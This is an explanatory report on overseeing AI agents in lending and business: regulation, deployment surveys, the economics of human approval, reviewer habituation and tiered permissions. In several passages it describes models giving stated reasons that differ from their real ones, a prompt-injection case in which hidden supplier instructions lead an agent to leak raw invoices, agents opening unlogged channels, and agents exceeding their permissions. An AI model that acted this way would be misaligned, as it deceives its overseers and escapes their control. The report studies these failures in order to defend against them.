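In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. The framework advises companies to assess risks and limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and inform and train users. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. This approach is close to the lender's directed design, but the framework also covers systems in which several agents work together.

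A company can also be liable for what its system tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. If the lender's intake agent promised an applicant a 9% interest rate, the lender probably could not escape liability by showing that another agent had set the rate at 12%.

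### Why a model's stated reasons may be wrong

A language model that recommends refusing a loan can give a clear, specific reason that had nothing to do with its recommendation. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing forces the explanation to match the computation that led to the recommendation.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for choosing A. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models by adding hints to the prompts. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.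 These models are old and the questions resembled exams, so the rates may not apply to a current lending system. But the lender would have to test its own system before assuming that the problem is gone.

Suppose the drafting agent recommends refusing a loan and gives "irregular income" as the reason, but the applicant's address in fact influenced the recommendation. The stated reason would breach the US rule that reasons must describe the factors actually considered, and it could hide discrimination. An underwriter who read the draft would see only a plausible explanation.

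The lender can test a reason by changing one fact and running the step again. If the agent still recommends refusal in ten out of ten runs with regular income, irregular income was probably not decisive. The lender can also change only the address to see whether it affects the recommendation. Each version needs several runs because the agent's answer may vary by chance.

A lender is safer if it doesn't depend on the model's explanation at all. In the directed system, code compares the debt ratio with the limit and blocks approval if the ratio is too high, so the lender knows the exact reason for the refusal, provided the agents read the payslip correctly. This works only for reasons that people can write as rules. When an underwriter refuses a loan on judgement, the lender depends on the underwriter's explanation, which can also be mistaken, though the lender can at least question the underwriter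 about it.

### Does the law require an orchestrator?

None of the rules described here requires an orchestrator or forbids peer agents. They regulate the decision, the records and the people in charge, and mostly let the company decide how to arrange its software. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when implementing human oversight.

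The same article limits that freedom by requiring the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and use the oversight measures the provider has indicated. For example, if a vendor's instructions for a credit-scoring product require an underwriter to approve each refusal before the next step runs, a lender that removes the approval step violates those instructions. A directed design can therefore be legally required for a particular product, even though the Act does not mention directed designs.

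In most cases, the connection between law and architecture is a practical one. A directed system makes some evidence easier to produce, but a peer system with good logs could often produce it too:

| What the lender has to show | In a directed system | In a logged peer system | What stays difficult in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | The underwriter at the approval gate | A named owner for each agent, and an underwriter who approves the outcome | Proving that the person had the time and authority to disagree |
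| Which steps led to the refusal | The sequence is in the code, and the trace shows the route taken | A complete record of messages, senders and tool calls | A model may answer differently if the lender runs the step again |
| Why the lender refused | Code stores the rule that failed | The agents must record one deciding factor before the case closes | A model's stated reason may not be the actual one |
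| Where a person could intervene | Before any step the orchestrator starts | At the tools, or through a switch that withdraws every agent's access | Reversing actions already taken |

The largest difference is in the third row. In the earlier peer example, the fraud agent objected to a phone number on the payslips and the credit agent defended the application. If the group then refused the loan, even a perfect log would contain both arguments but not show which one decided the case. The lender could require a final statement of reasons, but one of the agents would have to write it after the decision. A directed system has the same weakness wherever it leaves the recommendation to a model, so its advantage depends on how many of the decisive rules are in code.

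An orchestrator doesn't necessarily make a trace shorter either. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, peers took slightly fewer turns per task than the orchestrated team. A fixed sequence is easier to audit because every file passes through the same named steps. An auditor can take 500 refusals and compare the affordability step in all of them. With peers, that check may happen at a different point in each conversation, or not at all, so the auditor has to look for it first.

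In either design, a company may not be able to reproduce every step of a decision. The lender can rerun its affordability code years later and get the same ratio, but the model that read the payslip may no longer be available. The lender should therefore store the extracted figures and the original documents, so that a person can check the figures against the documents without running any agent.

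A peer system's log also has to be complete, which is harder to guarantee when agents can open new channels, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 test. If the lender's agents can message one another only through a service that records everything, the lender can keep a reliable record without an orchestrator. If the agents also have web browsers and email accounts, the lender cannot be sure that its log includes the messages that led to the refusal.

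## What do companies deploy, and why?

Most teams that have described their systems to researchers have their agents follow a sequence of steps that people set in advance, although the law mostly leaves companies free to use peer agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. Fourteen of the teams had systems in full production and six were running pilots. Of the 306 valid survey responses, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot, and the researchers based their main results on those.

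Among respondents with deployed agents, 80% said they built them to increase productivity and 12% to reduce risk.

### Fixed steps and short runs

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, with agents working inside individual steps. The survey results suggest a similar pattern, although far fewer than 86 people answered some questions.

| Finding | Number of answers | What the researchers asked |
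|---|---|---|
| 93% of systems mainly served people (52% employees, 40% customers) | 67 | Who or what uses the system directly |
| 68% ran at most ten steps, and 47% at most four | 60 | How many steps the system can take before it needs input from its user |
| 74% used human evaluation | 31 | Which methods give the team confidence in the output |
| 38% put technical performance first | 29 | How the team ranks five areas by importance |

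One interviewed team's agents prepare requests asking health insurers to approve treatments, which nurses and other clinicians would otherwise do. The agents look up the patient's coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary and identify risks, always in that order. They decide how to complete each task but cannot change its goal. A model then scores its confidence in each result, and experts review the low-confidence results and a random sample of the others.

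This team finds out about mistakes slowly, through a financial loss or a late approval for a patient. Public test data is scarce in regulated fields, so the team spent months collecting and labelling its own. With so little feedback, the team would find it hard to tell whether giving the agents more freedom had made their work better or worse.

Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without constraints. The agent moves programs to newer versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It works in a sandbox that mirrors the real system, and its changes reach the real code only after they pass automated tests. A bad idea therefore wastes little more than computing time. The team can also quickly see from the tests whether a change works, whereas a lender has no such test for whether a new applicant will repay.

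The other teams limited the damage in different ways. Six gave their agents read-only access, so an agent that investigates a system failure can write a report but leaves the repair to an engineer. One team put its own layer of software between the agents and the production tools. Another gave each agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that agents could still get around these limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

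Many teams also released their agents to employees first, because mistakes inside the company do less harm and colleagues can step in. Waiting for them was rarely a problem, since two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Several teams said their agents were still about ten times faster than the people who had done the work before.

### What the step count leaves out

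The ten-step figure is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because it is hard to tell from the number of steps who sets their order. An agent that searches three databases, answers a question and waits for the next one has taken at most four steps, even if nobody checks the answer. By this measure, the lender's directed system would count as less constrained, because its models take at least 12 steps before the underwriter sees the file: one to choose the route, nine to read the documents, one for the policy check and one for the draft.

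The 74% counts respondents who used human evaluation, including expert review and deliberate attempts to break the system, so it is also not a count of approval gates. Respondents could choose several methods, and about half of them also used a model as a judge. The study's abstract describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but the survey had no question about which method mattered most.

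Pan and colleagues studied systems that had reached users, without a comparison group of abandoned projects, so they cannot show that fixed workflows made success more likely. They also don't report how many systems had agents that messaged one another, so their study provides more evidence about fixed sequences and human involvement than about topology.

Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and from events linked to the University of California, Berkeley. Even if the 60 people who answered the question about steps had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 79%. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews are more useful for that purpose than the percentages because the teams explained their choices.

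### Reliability or regulation?

The engineers in this study seldom considered regulation most important, though it is a common explanation for why companies constrain their agents. When they ranked five areas by importance for development and deployment, 38% ranked technical performance first, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for transparency and governance.

Only 29 people answered, and these percentages represent 11, 5 and 1 of them. The other 12 put data quality or integration with other systems first. If technical performance and compliance were in fact equally common first choices, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in five.

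The categories are also broad. "Technical performance" covers speed, scalability and computing resources as well as reliability, so the 11 people may not all have had reliability in mind. "Compliance and user trust" includes privacy and whether people will use the product, so fewer than five may have been thinking of regulation. Most respondents were engineers, who deal with failures every day and may leave legal questions to colleagues.

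The obstacles people report seem to depend on their job roles. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) describes a survey in which security and compliance were the top obstacles. Business and IT leaders gave these concerns the most weight, while the specialists who run the systems complained about fragmented tools more often than leaders did.

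Seven of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did not have good enough tests and relied on experts while they built them. Five teams found that their agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when the agents had to combine different kinds of data. Five teams, including some of those above, had to limit what their agents did because of older systems with existing security and compliance requirements. Legal restrictions on sharing sensitive data also led some companies to choose open models they could run themselves.

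Managers give similar reasons. Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises IT departments, surveyed 360 people in charge of business software. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendors' protection against invented answers, and 74% saw agents as a new way for attackers to get in. Just 13% strongly agreed that they had the right structures to govern agents. Cleanlab, which sells software for checking AI output, surveyed technical teams for *AI Agents in Production 2025* and found that fewer than one in three were satisfied with their tools for monitoring and evaluating agents.

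Buyers also look for control when choosing software to coordinate their agents. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of 107 companies by the technology publication VentureBeat. Flexibility was the most common main consideration (29%), followed by security and permissions (17%), reliability (15%) and control over what agents do (15%). Only 4% named total cost.

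These answers do not isolate the effect of regulation, since a company may want good security whether or not a law requires it. The claim that regulation is the main reason companies use directed systems therefore has little direct support. The EU's duties for credit-scoring systems had also not begun when Pan and colleagues collected their data, which weakens the claim further. But older laws on lending and data protection already applied, and companies may prepare for new laws early.

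Reliability and regulation are also hard to separate. If a lender's lawyers worry that a wrong refusal could breach the law, they may ask the engineers for a lower error rate, and the engineers would then report a reliability problem even though a legal duty made it urgent. Reliability alone may still be reason enough to check agents' work. The insurance team would have good reason to do so even without a law, because its agents' mistakes can cost money and delay a patient's treatment.

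### From 10% to 98%

The interviews are about a year old, and the strongest models they cover, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, are well behind current ones. Newer surveys could show whether companies have since loosened their controls, but their results vary widely.

Much of the variation between surveys comes from differences in their questions. Several of the organisations behind the surveys also sell related products or advice. Sostav's Russian-language article *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* covers a survey by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT services company. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on research and includes comments from the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) covers a survey linked to Illumio,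 which sells software that limits what computers on a network can reach. Millares's *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (2026) reports on a survey by Caylent, which helps companies run systems in the cloud.

| Survey | Who answered | What "yes" means | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS, in Sostav | Over 1,300 executives | Agents decide in several business functions without human approval | 10% |
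| Gartner | 360 IT leaders | The company is considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight | 15% |
| Avanade, in Help Net Security | 3,600 business decision-makers | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI |
| Illumio, in Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI now does things that would have needed approval a year ago | 70% |
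| Caylent, in Millares | Enterprise leaders | They would let agents change live systems if the right safeguards were in place | 98% |

Gartner's 15% includes companies that were only considering full autonomy, so the share using it was probably lower. In the same survey, 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some kind of agent. Most of these companies were therefore not considering fully autonomous agents in mid-2025.

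The Avanade figure, which seems to show the opposite, uses a much looser definition. That definition covers predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which normally repeats scripted steps on a screen, as well as agents. A lender whose fixed workflow paid out loans without review could also answer "yes", even though its agents had no freedom to plan. The figure is therefore better evidence that companies often skip reviews than that they let agents organise themselves.

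The 70% in the Illumio survey shows a change over one year but not how far each company went. A company that stopped requiring approval to restart a printer counts the same as one that stopped requiring it for payments. The 98% from Caylent is even less informative, because respondents could imagine whatever safeguards they liked.

Surveys that ask more specific questions get more consistent answers. In the Illumio survey, roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system without anyone checking its work. In the October 2026 survey on IT operations, 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomous operations within two years, but 77% said their organisation hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Most wanted AI to propose the work and people to oversee key decisions. These surveys suggest that a minority of companies have given up,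 or are willing to give up, human approval for consequential IT changes. The figures don't cover high-stakes decisions about loans or employees.

### How many companies use agents at all?

Estimates of ordinary adoption also depend on the definition. According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, only 17% of organisations had deployed agents, though more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also considers fully autonomous agents not ready for most business uses.

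*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which received 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. Among companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The average across the two groups is about 29%. "Scaling" should be a stricter test than "deployed", so the gap between this figure and Gartner's 17% must come from differences in the samples or in what each survey counts as an agent.

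McKinsey defined agents as systems that can autonomously plan and carry out several steps in a workflow. The definition does not depend on whether a person approves the result, so the insurance team's agents could count. The growth from 27% to 40% therefore does not show that large companies are moving towards unsupervised agents.

Companies that use agents often use them in only a few departments. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites McKinsey's finding that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Much of the output in the first three is text or code that a person can check before anything irreversible happens.

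The McKinsey survey also provides some evidence that human review and heavy use of agents can go together. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 "high performers", respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their company's operating profit and described its value as significant. Their companies were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most departments, and were also more likely to have decided when a person needs to check a model's output. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies review agents' work mainly because they are behind on AI. It does not show that human review raises profits, since well-run companies may be more likely both to review output and to profit from AI.

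### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

In VentureBeat's July 2026 survey, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they already let some changes go live after automated tests alone or were preparing to do so within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 56% a month later.

These percentages combine current practice with plans. In August, 32% already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were preparing to. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, an increase Plumb describes as statistically significant.

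The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at companies that use autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would give the 56% a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But VentureBeat drew separate groups of volunteers from its readers and panel members each month, so part of the fall may be due to a change in who responded. The August group included more people with the final say on purchases, but this cannot fully explain the fall, because the share also fell among them, from 88% to 61%.

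An earlier survey makes the trend look less steady. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* reports a June figure of 66% of 157 respondents. If that included companies without autonomous agents, the comparable August figure would be 47%, still a fall. Three months of volunteer surveys are too little to establish a lasting change, and Plumb notes that the data do not show why companies became more cautious.

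One possible reason is that their tests missed serious faults. In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release said that, within the past year, an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer. The share of companies using OpenAI's evaluation tools still rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, so companies had not given up on testing. They may instead have decided to use the tests to inform a person's decision, much as the insurance team uses its confidence scores.

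### Autonomy that nobody approved

How managers describe their systems may not match how the systems work. A company could sincerely call its agents supervised while running software that acts whenever an email arrives.

Staufer and colleagues found this gap in the design of business products. Their index of 30 agents includes 13 platforms on which companies build agents for office work. People choose the triggers, actions and limits during design, so the platform has little autonomy at that stage. Once deployed, the agents often operate at levels 3 to 5 on the user-role scale, and at level 5 the user only watches. The researchers name six platforms on which events such as a new email or a database change can start an agent without any human involvement in the task: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

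In HubSpot's Breeze, actions by an agent that a customer creates require approval by default, though the customer can change this setting. Agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues also found no documented way to stop a running agent in Breeze, watsonx or n8n, and some business platforms can only stop all agents at once.

These findings show what the products allow but don't measure how most customers use them. The researchers relied on public documents, did not test the agents' behaviour and rated the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. They also excluded single-field products and those below a minimum level of autonomy, which leaves out many constrained systems. The index therefore doesn't contradict the interviews by Pan and colleagues, since a customer could use the same platform to build either a strict workflow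 or an agent that acts without review.

Other evidence suggests that some companies lose control of their agents. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a Salt Labs survey of about 380 security and technology professionals. Salt Labs is part of a company that sells security software. Half of the respondents had confirmed or suspected that an agent did something unauthorised in the past year, and 77% said their agents linked actions across other agents, tools and outside services in sequences that no single team had designed.

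If accurate, the 77% is some of the strongest evidence against the view that companies mostly run directed systems. But the question does not separate agents that message one another from a single agent that picks its own tools, so we can't tell from the answers how common peer systems are. Salt Security also benefits when companies worry about their agents. It found that only 17.5% can automatically stop a misbehaving agent, which would be a problem with either kind of system.

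The survey linked to Illumio found a similar weakness in monitoring. While 84% of respondents said they could see how AI accesses their systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Help Net Security that companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and plan to restrict it later, but rarely do. Illumio sells such restrictions, so it has an interest in this explanation, but a pilot could plausibly keep more permissions than anyone intended in this way.

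Fully autonomous teams of agents still seem rare, even among VentureBeat's readers. Plumb reports that only 2% of the 107 companies in its survey on coordination software said that more than three-quarters of their systems were advanced and largely autonomous. Another 14% said that between half and three-quarters were complex pipelines with several agents. The rest put the share at half or less, and many of their "agents" were basic assistants. Yet 21% of the companies could not stop an agent's spending in real time and relied on checking the logs afterwards, so some companies with mostly simpler agents also lacked this basic control.

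### Forecasts for the next few years

Some companies that give their agents more freedom may later take it back. Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after an incident. Gartner does not explain in the announcement how it arrived at this number, and it sells advice on governance.

The forecast also fits poorly with Gartner's own adoption figure, which shows that just 17% of organisations had deployed agents of any kind. If the 40% refers to all enterprises, adoption would have to more than double before that many could demote an autonomous agent. The forecast is more plausible if it refers only to enterprises that already run autonomous agents.

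*AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), by the consultancy Deloitte, reports a survey of business leaders in which 61% expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people providing oversight. Yet 75% agreed that agents create more value by working with people than through automation alone.

Such expectations can be very inaccurate, even a year ahead. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their company's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

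## When is human approval worth its cost?

A review costs a company the same whether or not the agent has made a mistake, so it pays only when mistakes are frequent or expensive enough. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the share of errors that a reviewer catches and *c* the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss per action is *pL*. With review, the company pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

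*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer catches 70% of its errors and a review costs $12. Review is then worth its cost only when an error would lose more than $12 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $857. Reviewing a $40 refund would save $0.56 on average, so the refund should go through without review. Reviewing a $5,000 loan would save up to $70 on average, so an underwriter should look at it.

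The break-even calculation should use the error rate for the type of case being reviewed. If the 10% of applicants with irregular incomes account for 60% of the errors, the agent is wrong in 12% of their files and 0.9% of the others. The break-even loss is then about $143 for applicants with irregular incomes and $1,930 for the rest.

Reviewers also reject some correct actions. If they reject a share *f* of these and each rejection costs the company *G*, review has to save more than *c* + (1 − *p*)*fG*. If *f* is 2% and the company loses $300 in profit on each wrongly rejected loan, the break-even loss rises from $857 to $1,277.

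### Where the rule fails

Some reviews are compulsory regardless of the expected loss. For example, a Californian employer that relies primarily on an automated system to dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the output.

The rule also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to losses a company could not survive or reverse. Suppose an action has a one in ten million chance of destroying all the lender's records, at a cost of $50 million. By the formula, a review saves only $3.50, so the lender should skip it. It would be better to remove the agent's permission to delete records. The formula also leaves out harm to other people, such as the stranger who ends up with a $15,000 debt, unless the lender includes it in *L*.

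The delay caused by human approval can matter more than the reviewer's time. If an agent finds that a thief is using a customer's card, it should freeze the card at once and let an employee lift the freeze later. An employee should approve a loan payout before it is made, because waiting a few hours does little harm and the lender may never get the money back.

The rule treats each decision separately, so it misses a fault that repeats. Suppose a shop's agent approves 3,000 refunds of $40 a day, and a change to its prompt makes one in ten wrong. The shop loses $12,000 a day, although no single refund is worth reviewing. Suppose employees check a random 30 refunds a day and catch 70% of the errors they see. This costs $360 a day and gives them an 89% chance of finding the fault on the first day. A fault that affects one refund in a hundred would take them about five days on average. A daily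 spending limit would contain the loss until they find the fault.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The rule depends heavily on *d*, which companies rarely measure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

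If the lender's reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, the break-even loss in the example would rise from $857 to about $4,400. If they caught 5%, it would be $12,000, and reviewing a $5,000 loan would cost more than it saved.

An underwriter might do much better than these testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automatic check. Still, the commands were obviously dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

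A smaller experiment found higher detection rates and tested what reviewers need to see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

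Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

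Volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompts gave more information. The benefit of the last step, which only reorganised the facts, is less certain. The adjusted reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two prompts.

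Rejections of safe requests matter more in practice than in the experiment. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe. At the rates in the table, reviewers with the short description would catch 9 of them and reject 82 safe requests. With the best prompt, they would catch 15 and reject 139 safe requests. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably reject fewer safe ones, but they might also miss more unsafe ones.

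Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations made people rely too much on an AI's advice unless the explanations also made the advice easier to check. They also cite a study in which a display helped people find errors in agents' traces faster but gave them false confidence.

### How approval becomes routine

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove that they are careless. If 2% of the commands were wrong and users caught every one, they would still approve 98%. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. A plan describes an outcome that they can judge, while a permission prompt usually shows a technical command in the middle of other work. Users may also reject plans because they prefer a different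 approach.

Reviewers of finished code seem to become less demanding with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. The median time between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because of growing backlogs. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

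Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality directly, so the agents may have improved. They also found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. This is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because reviewers who find fewer problems will also write fewer comments.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that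 repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and are therefore poor evidence of trust.

Other users supervise agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with agents. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

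People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. These figures show how people supervise agents, but they don't measure how many errors people catch. Almost half of the agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface were for software engineering, where a user can often reverse a mistake, but a loan officer who interrupts an agent after a loan has been paid out is too late to stop the payment.

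### Fewer gates and better evidence

If a lender handles 2,000 applications a month and an underwriter has to confirm each of the 12 model steps in a file, the underwriters face 24,000 approvals. Requiring only one approval per file, before the payout, reduces this to 2,000 and leaves time to read each file.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to choose which actions need human approval. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list. A person decides the rest. The lists depend on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. The lender could forbid agents to edit the lending policy, let them request missing payslips without approval, and send every payout to an underwriter for approval.

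The approver also needs the right evidence. Based on the design Hossain and colleagues tested, an approval request should quote the original instruction, show the exact action, state its combined effect and link to the records behind that statement. For a loan, the screen might show the payout account, the income figure beside the payslip it came from, and a warning that the account number changed after the credit check. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. After one practitioner in that study refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A refusal is therefore safer if it blocks the outcome as well as the particular command.

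Automatic checks can take over much of the routine work. In Anthropic's study, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. If such a check cost one cent and caught 89% of errors, the break-even loss would be about $0.56, so even the $40 refund would be worth checking. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent can often find a safer route by itself, and only about 7% of chats are interrupted.

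Adding a tired reviewer after a good classifier helps little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that Anthropic's classifier missed (about 5%). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points to the 11% of commands it missed and asks for more independent confirmation.

In outside tests that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to mislead three Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions failed. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models without the classifier, so the models' own resistance explains more of the result than the classifier does. In a separate test, Anthropic's improved classifier still missed 7% of the attacks designed to defeat it.

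Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals and showing reviewers how their own approval rates change over time. The lender could also measure *d* directly by planting known errors in a few files each week, with the payout disabled for those files. If underwriters caught 12 of 40 errors, the estimate would be 30%, and the lender would know its 70% assumption was wrong.

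### Permissions in tiers

A company can also vary an agent's freedom by type of action. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes five tiers. The right-hand column applies them to the lender.

| Tier | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Observe | Retrieve, summarise or classify, without changing anything | Read a payslip |
| L1: Draft | Write a recommendation that a person carries out | Recommend a smaller loan |
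| L2: Prepare | Set up an action that a person approves | Fill in the payout order |
| L3: Bounded execute | Carry out reversible or low-risk actions within a policy and a budget | Request a missing document |
| L4: High autonomy | Carry out high-impact work under continuous monitoring, after the company has formally accepted the risk | Pay out loans without review |

L2 here corresponds to level 4, the approver, on the user-role scale.

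deVadoss recommends setting the tier by an action's risk and reversibility, the agent's confidence and the available evidence. A more capable model does not automatically qualify for a higher tier, which fits the distinction that Feng and colleagues draw between capability and autonomy. In deVadoss's design, a written contract for each agent records its tier, its tools, its owner, the tests it must pass and the situations in which a person must approve its actions.

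The paper also simulates 10,000 company tasks. When deVadoss removed the human approval gates from the recommended design, the share of tasks completed without a policy violation or corrupted memory barely rose, from 70.1% to 70.8%. The share of tasks that went to a person fell from 39.4% to 4.1%, and the delay on the slowest tasks fell by about a fifth. Audit coverage also fell, from 88.8% to 79.6%.

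The results came from formulas with an assumed effect for each control, not from real agents and reviewers, so the apparent evidence against human approval depends on those assumptions. The lender cannot use the results to determine how many bad loans its underwriters would stop.

### Earning and losing a tier

Companies can also use the review-cost rule to decide when to move an agent to a higher tier. Review costs more than it saves when *p* falls below *c* / (*dL*). With the same illustrative figures, that threshold is 0.34% for a $5,000 loss and 0.11% for a $15,000 loss.

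A few dozen good results are not enough to show an error rate that low. If an audit finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The lender would therefore need about 875 error-free cases before it stopped reviewing $5,000 decisions, and about 2,600 for $15,000 decisions. If the auditors missed 30% of the errors, the lender would need 1,250 cases instead of 875 for the $5,000 decisions.

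Someone other than the usual reviewer needs to audit these cases carefully. If the lender counted ordinary approvals instead, a tired underwriter who approved everything would give the agent a perfect record. The audit should also include rare and difficult cases, because the lender can learn little from 875 salaried applicants about how the agent handles the self-employed.

An agent can earn a tier for one step without earning it for the whole process. An auditor can check the agent's reading of a payslip the same day, so the lender could soon stop reviewing each reading. The lender would have to keep reviewing loan recommendations for much longer, because their results appear much later.

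Demoting an agent should require less evidence than promoting it. If the true error rate were still 0.34%, the lender would find three or more errors in 200 audited cases only about 3% of the time, so three errors would be a reasonable trigger. One serious failure, such as a payment to a blocked account, should be enough to demote the agent. A new model, a major change to the prompt or a new group of customers should also send the agent back to a lower tier, because its record no longer describes the system in use.

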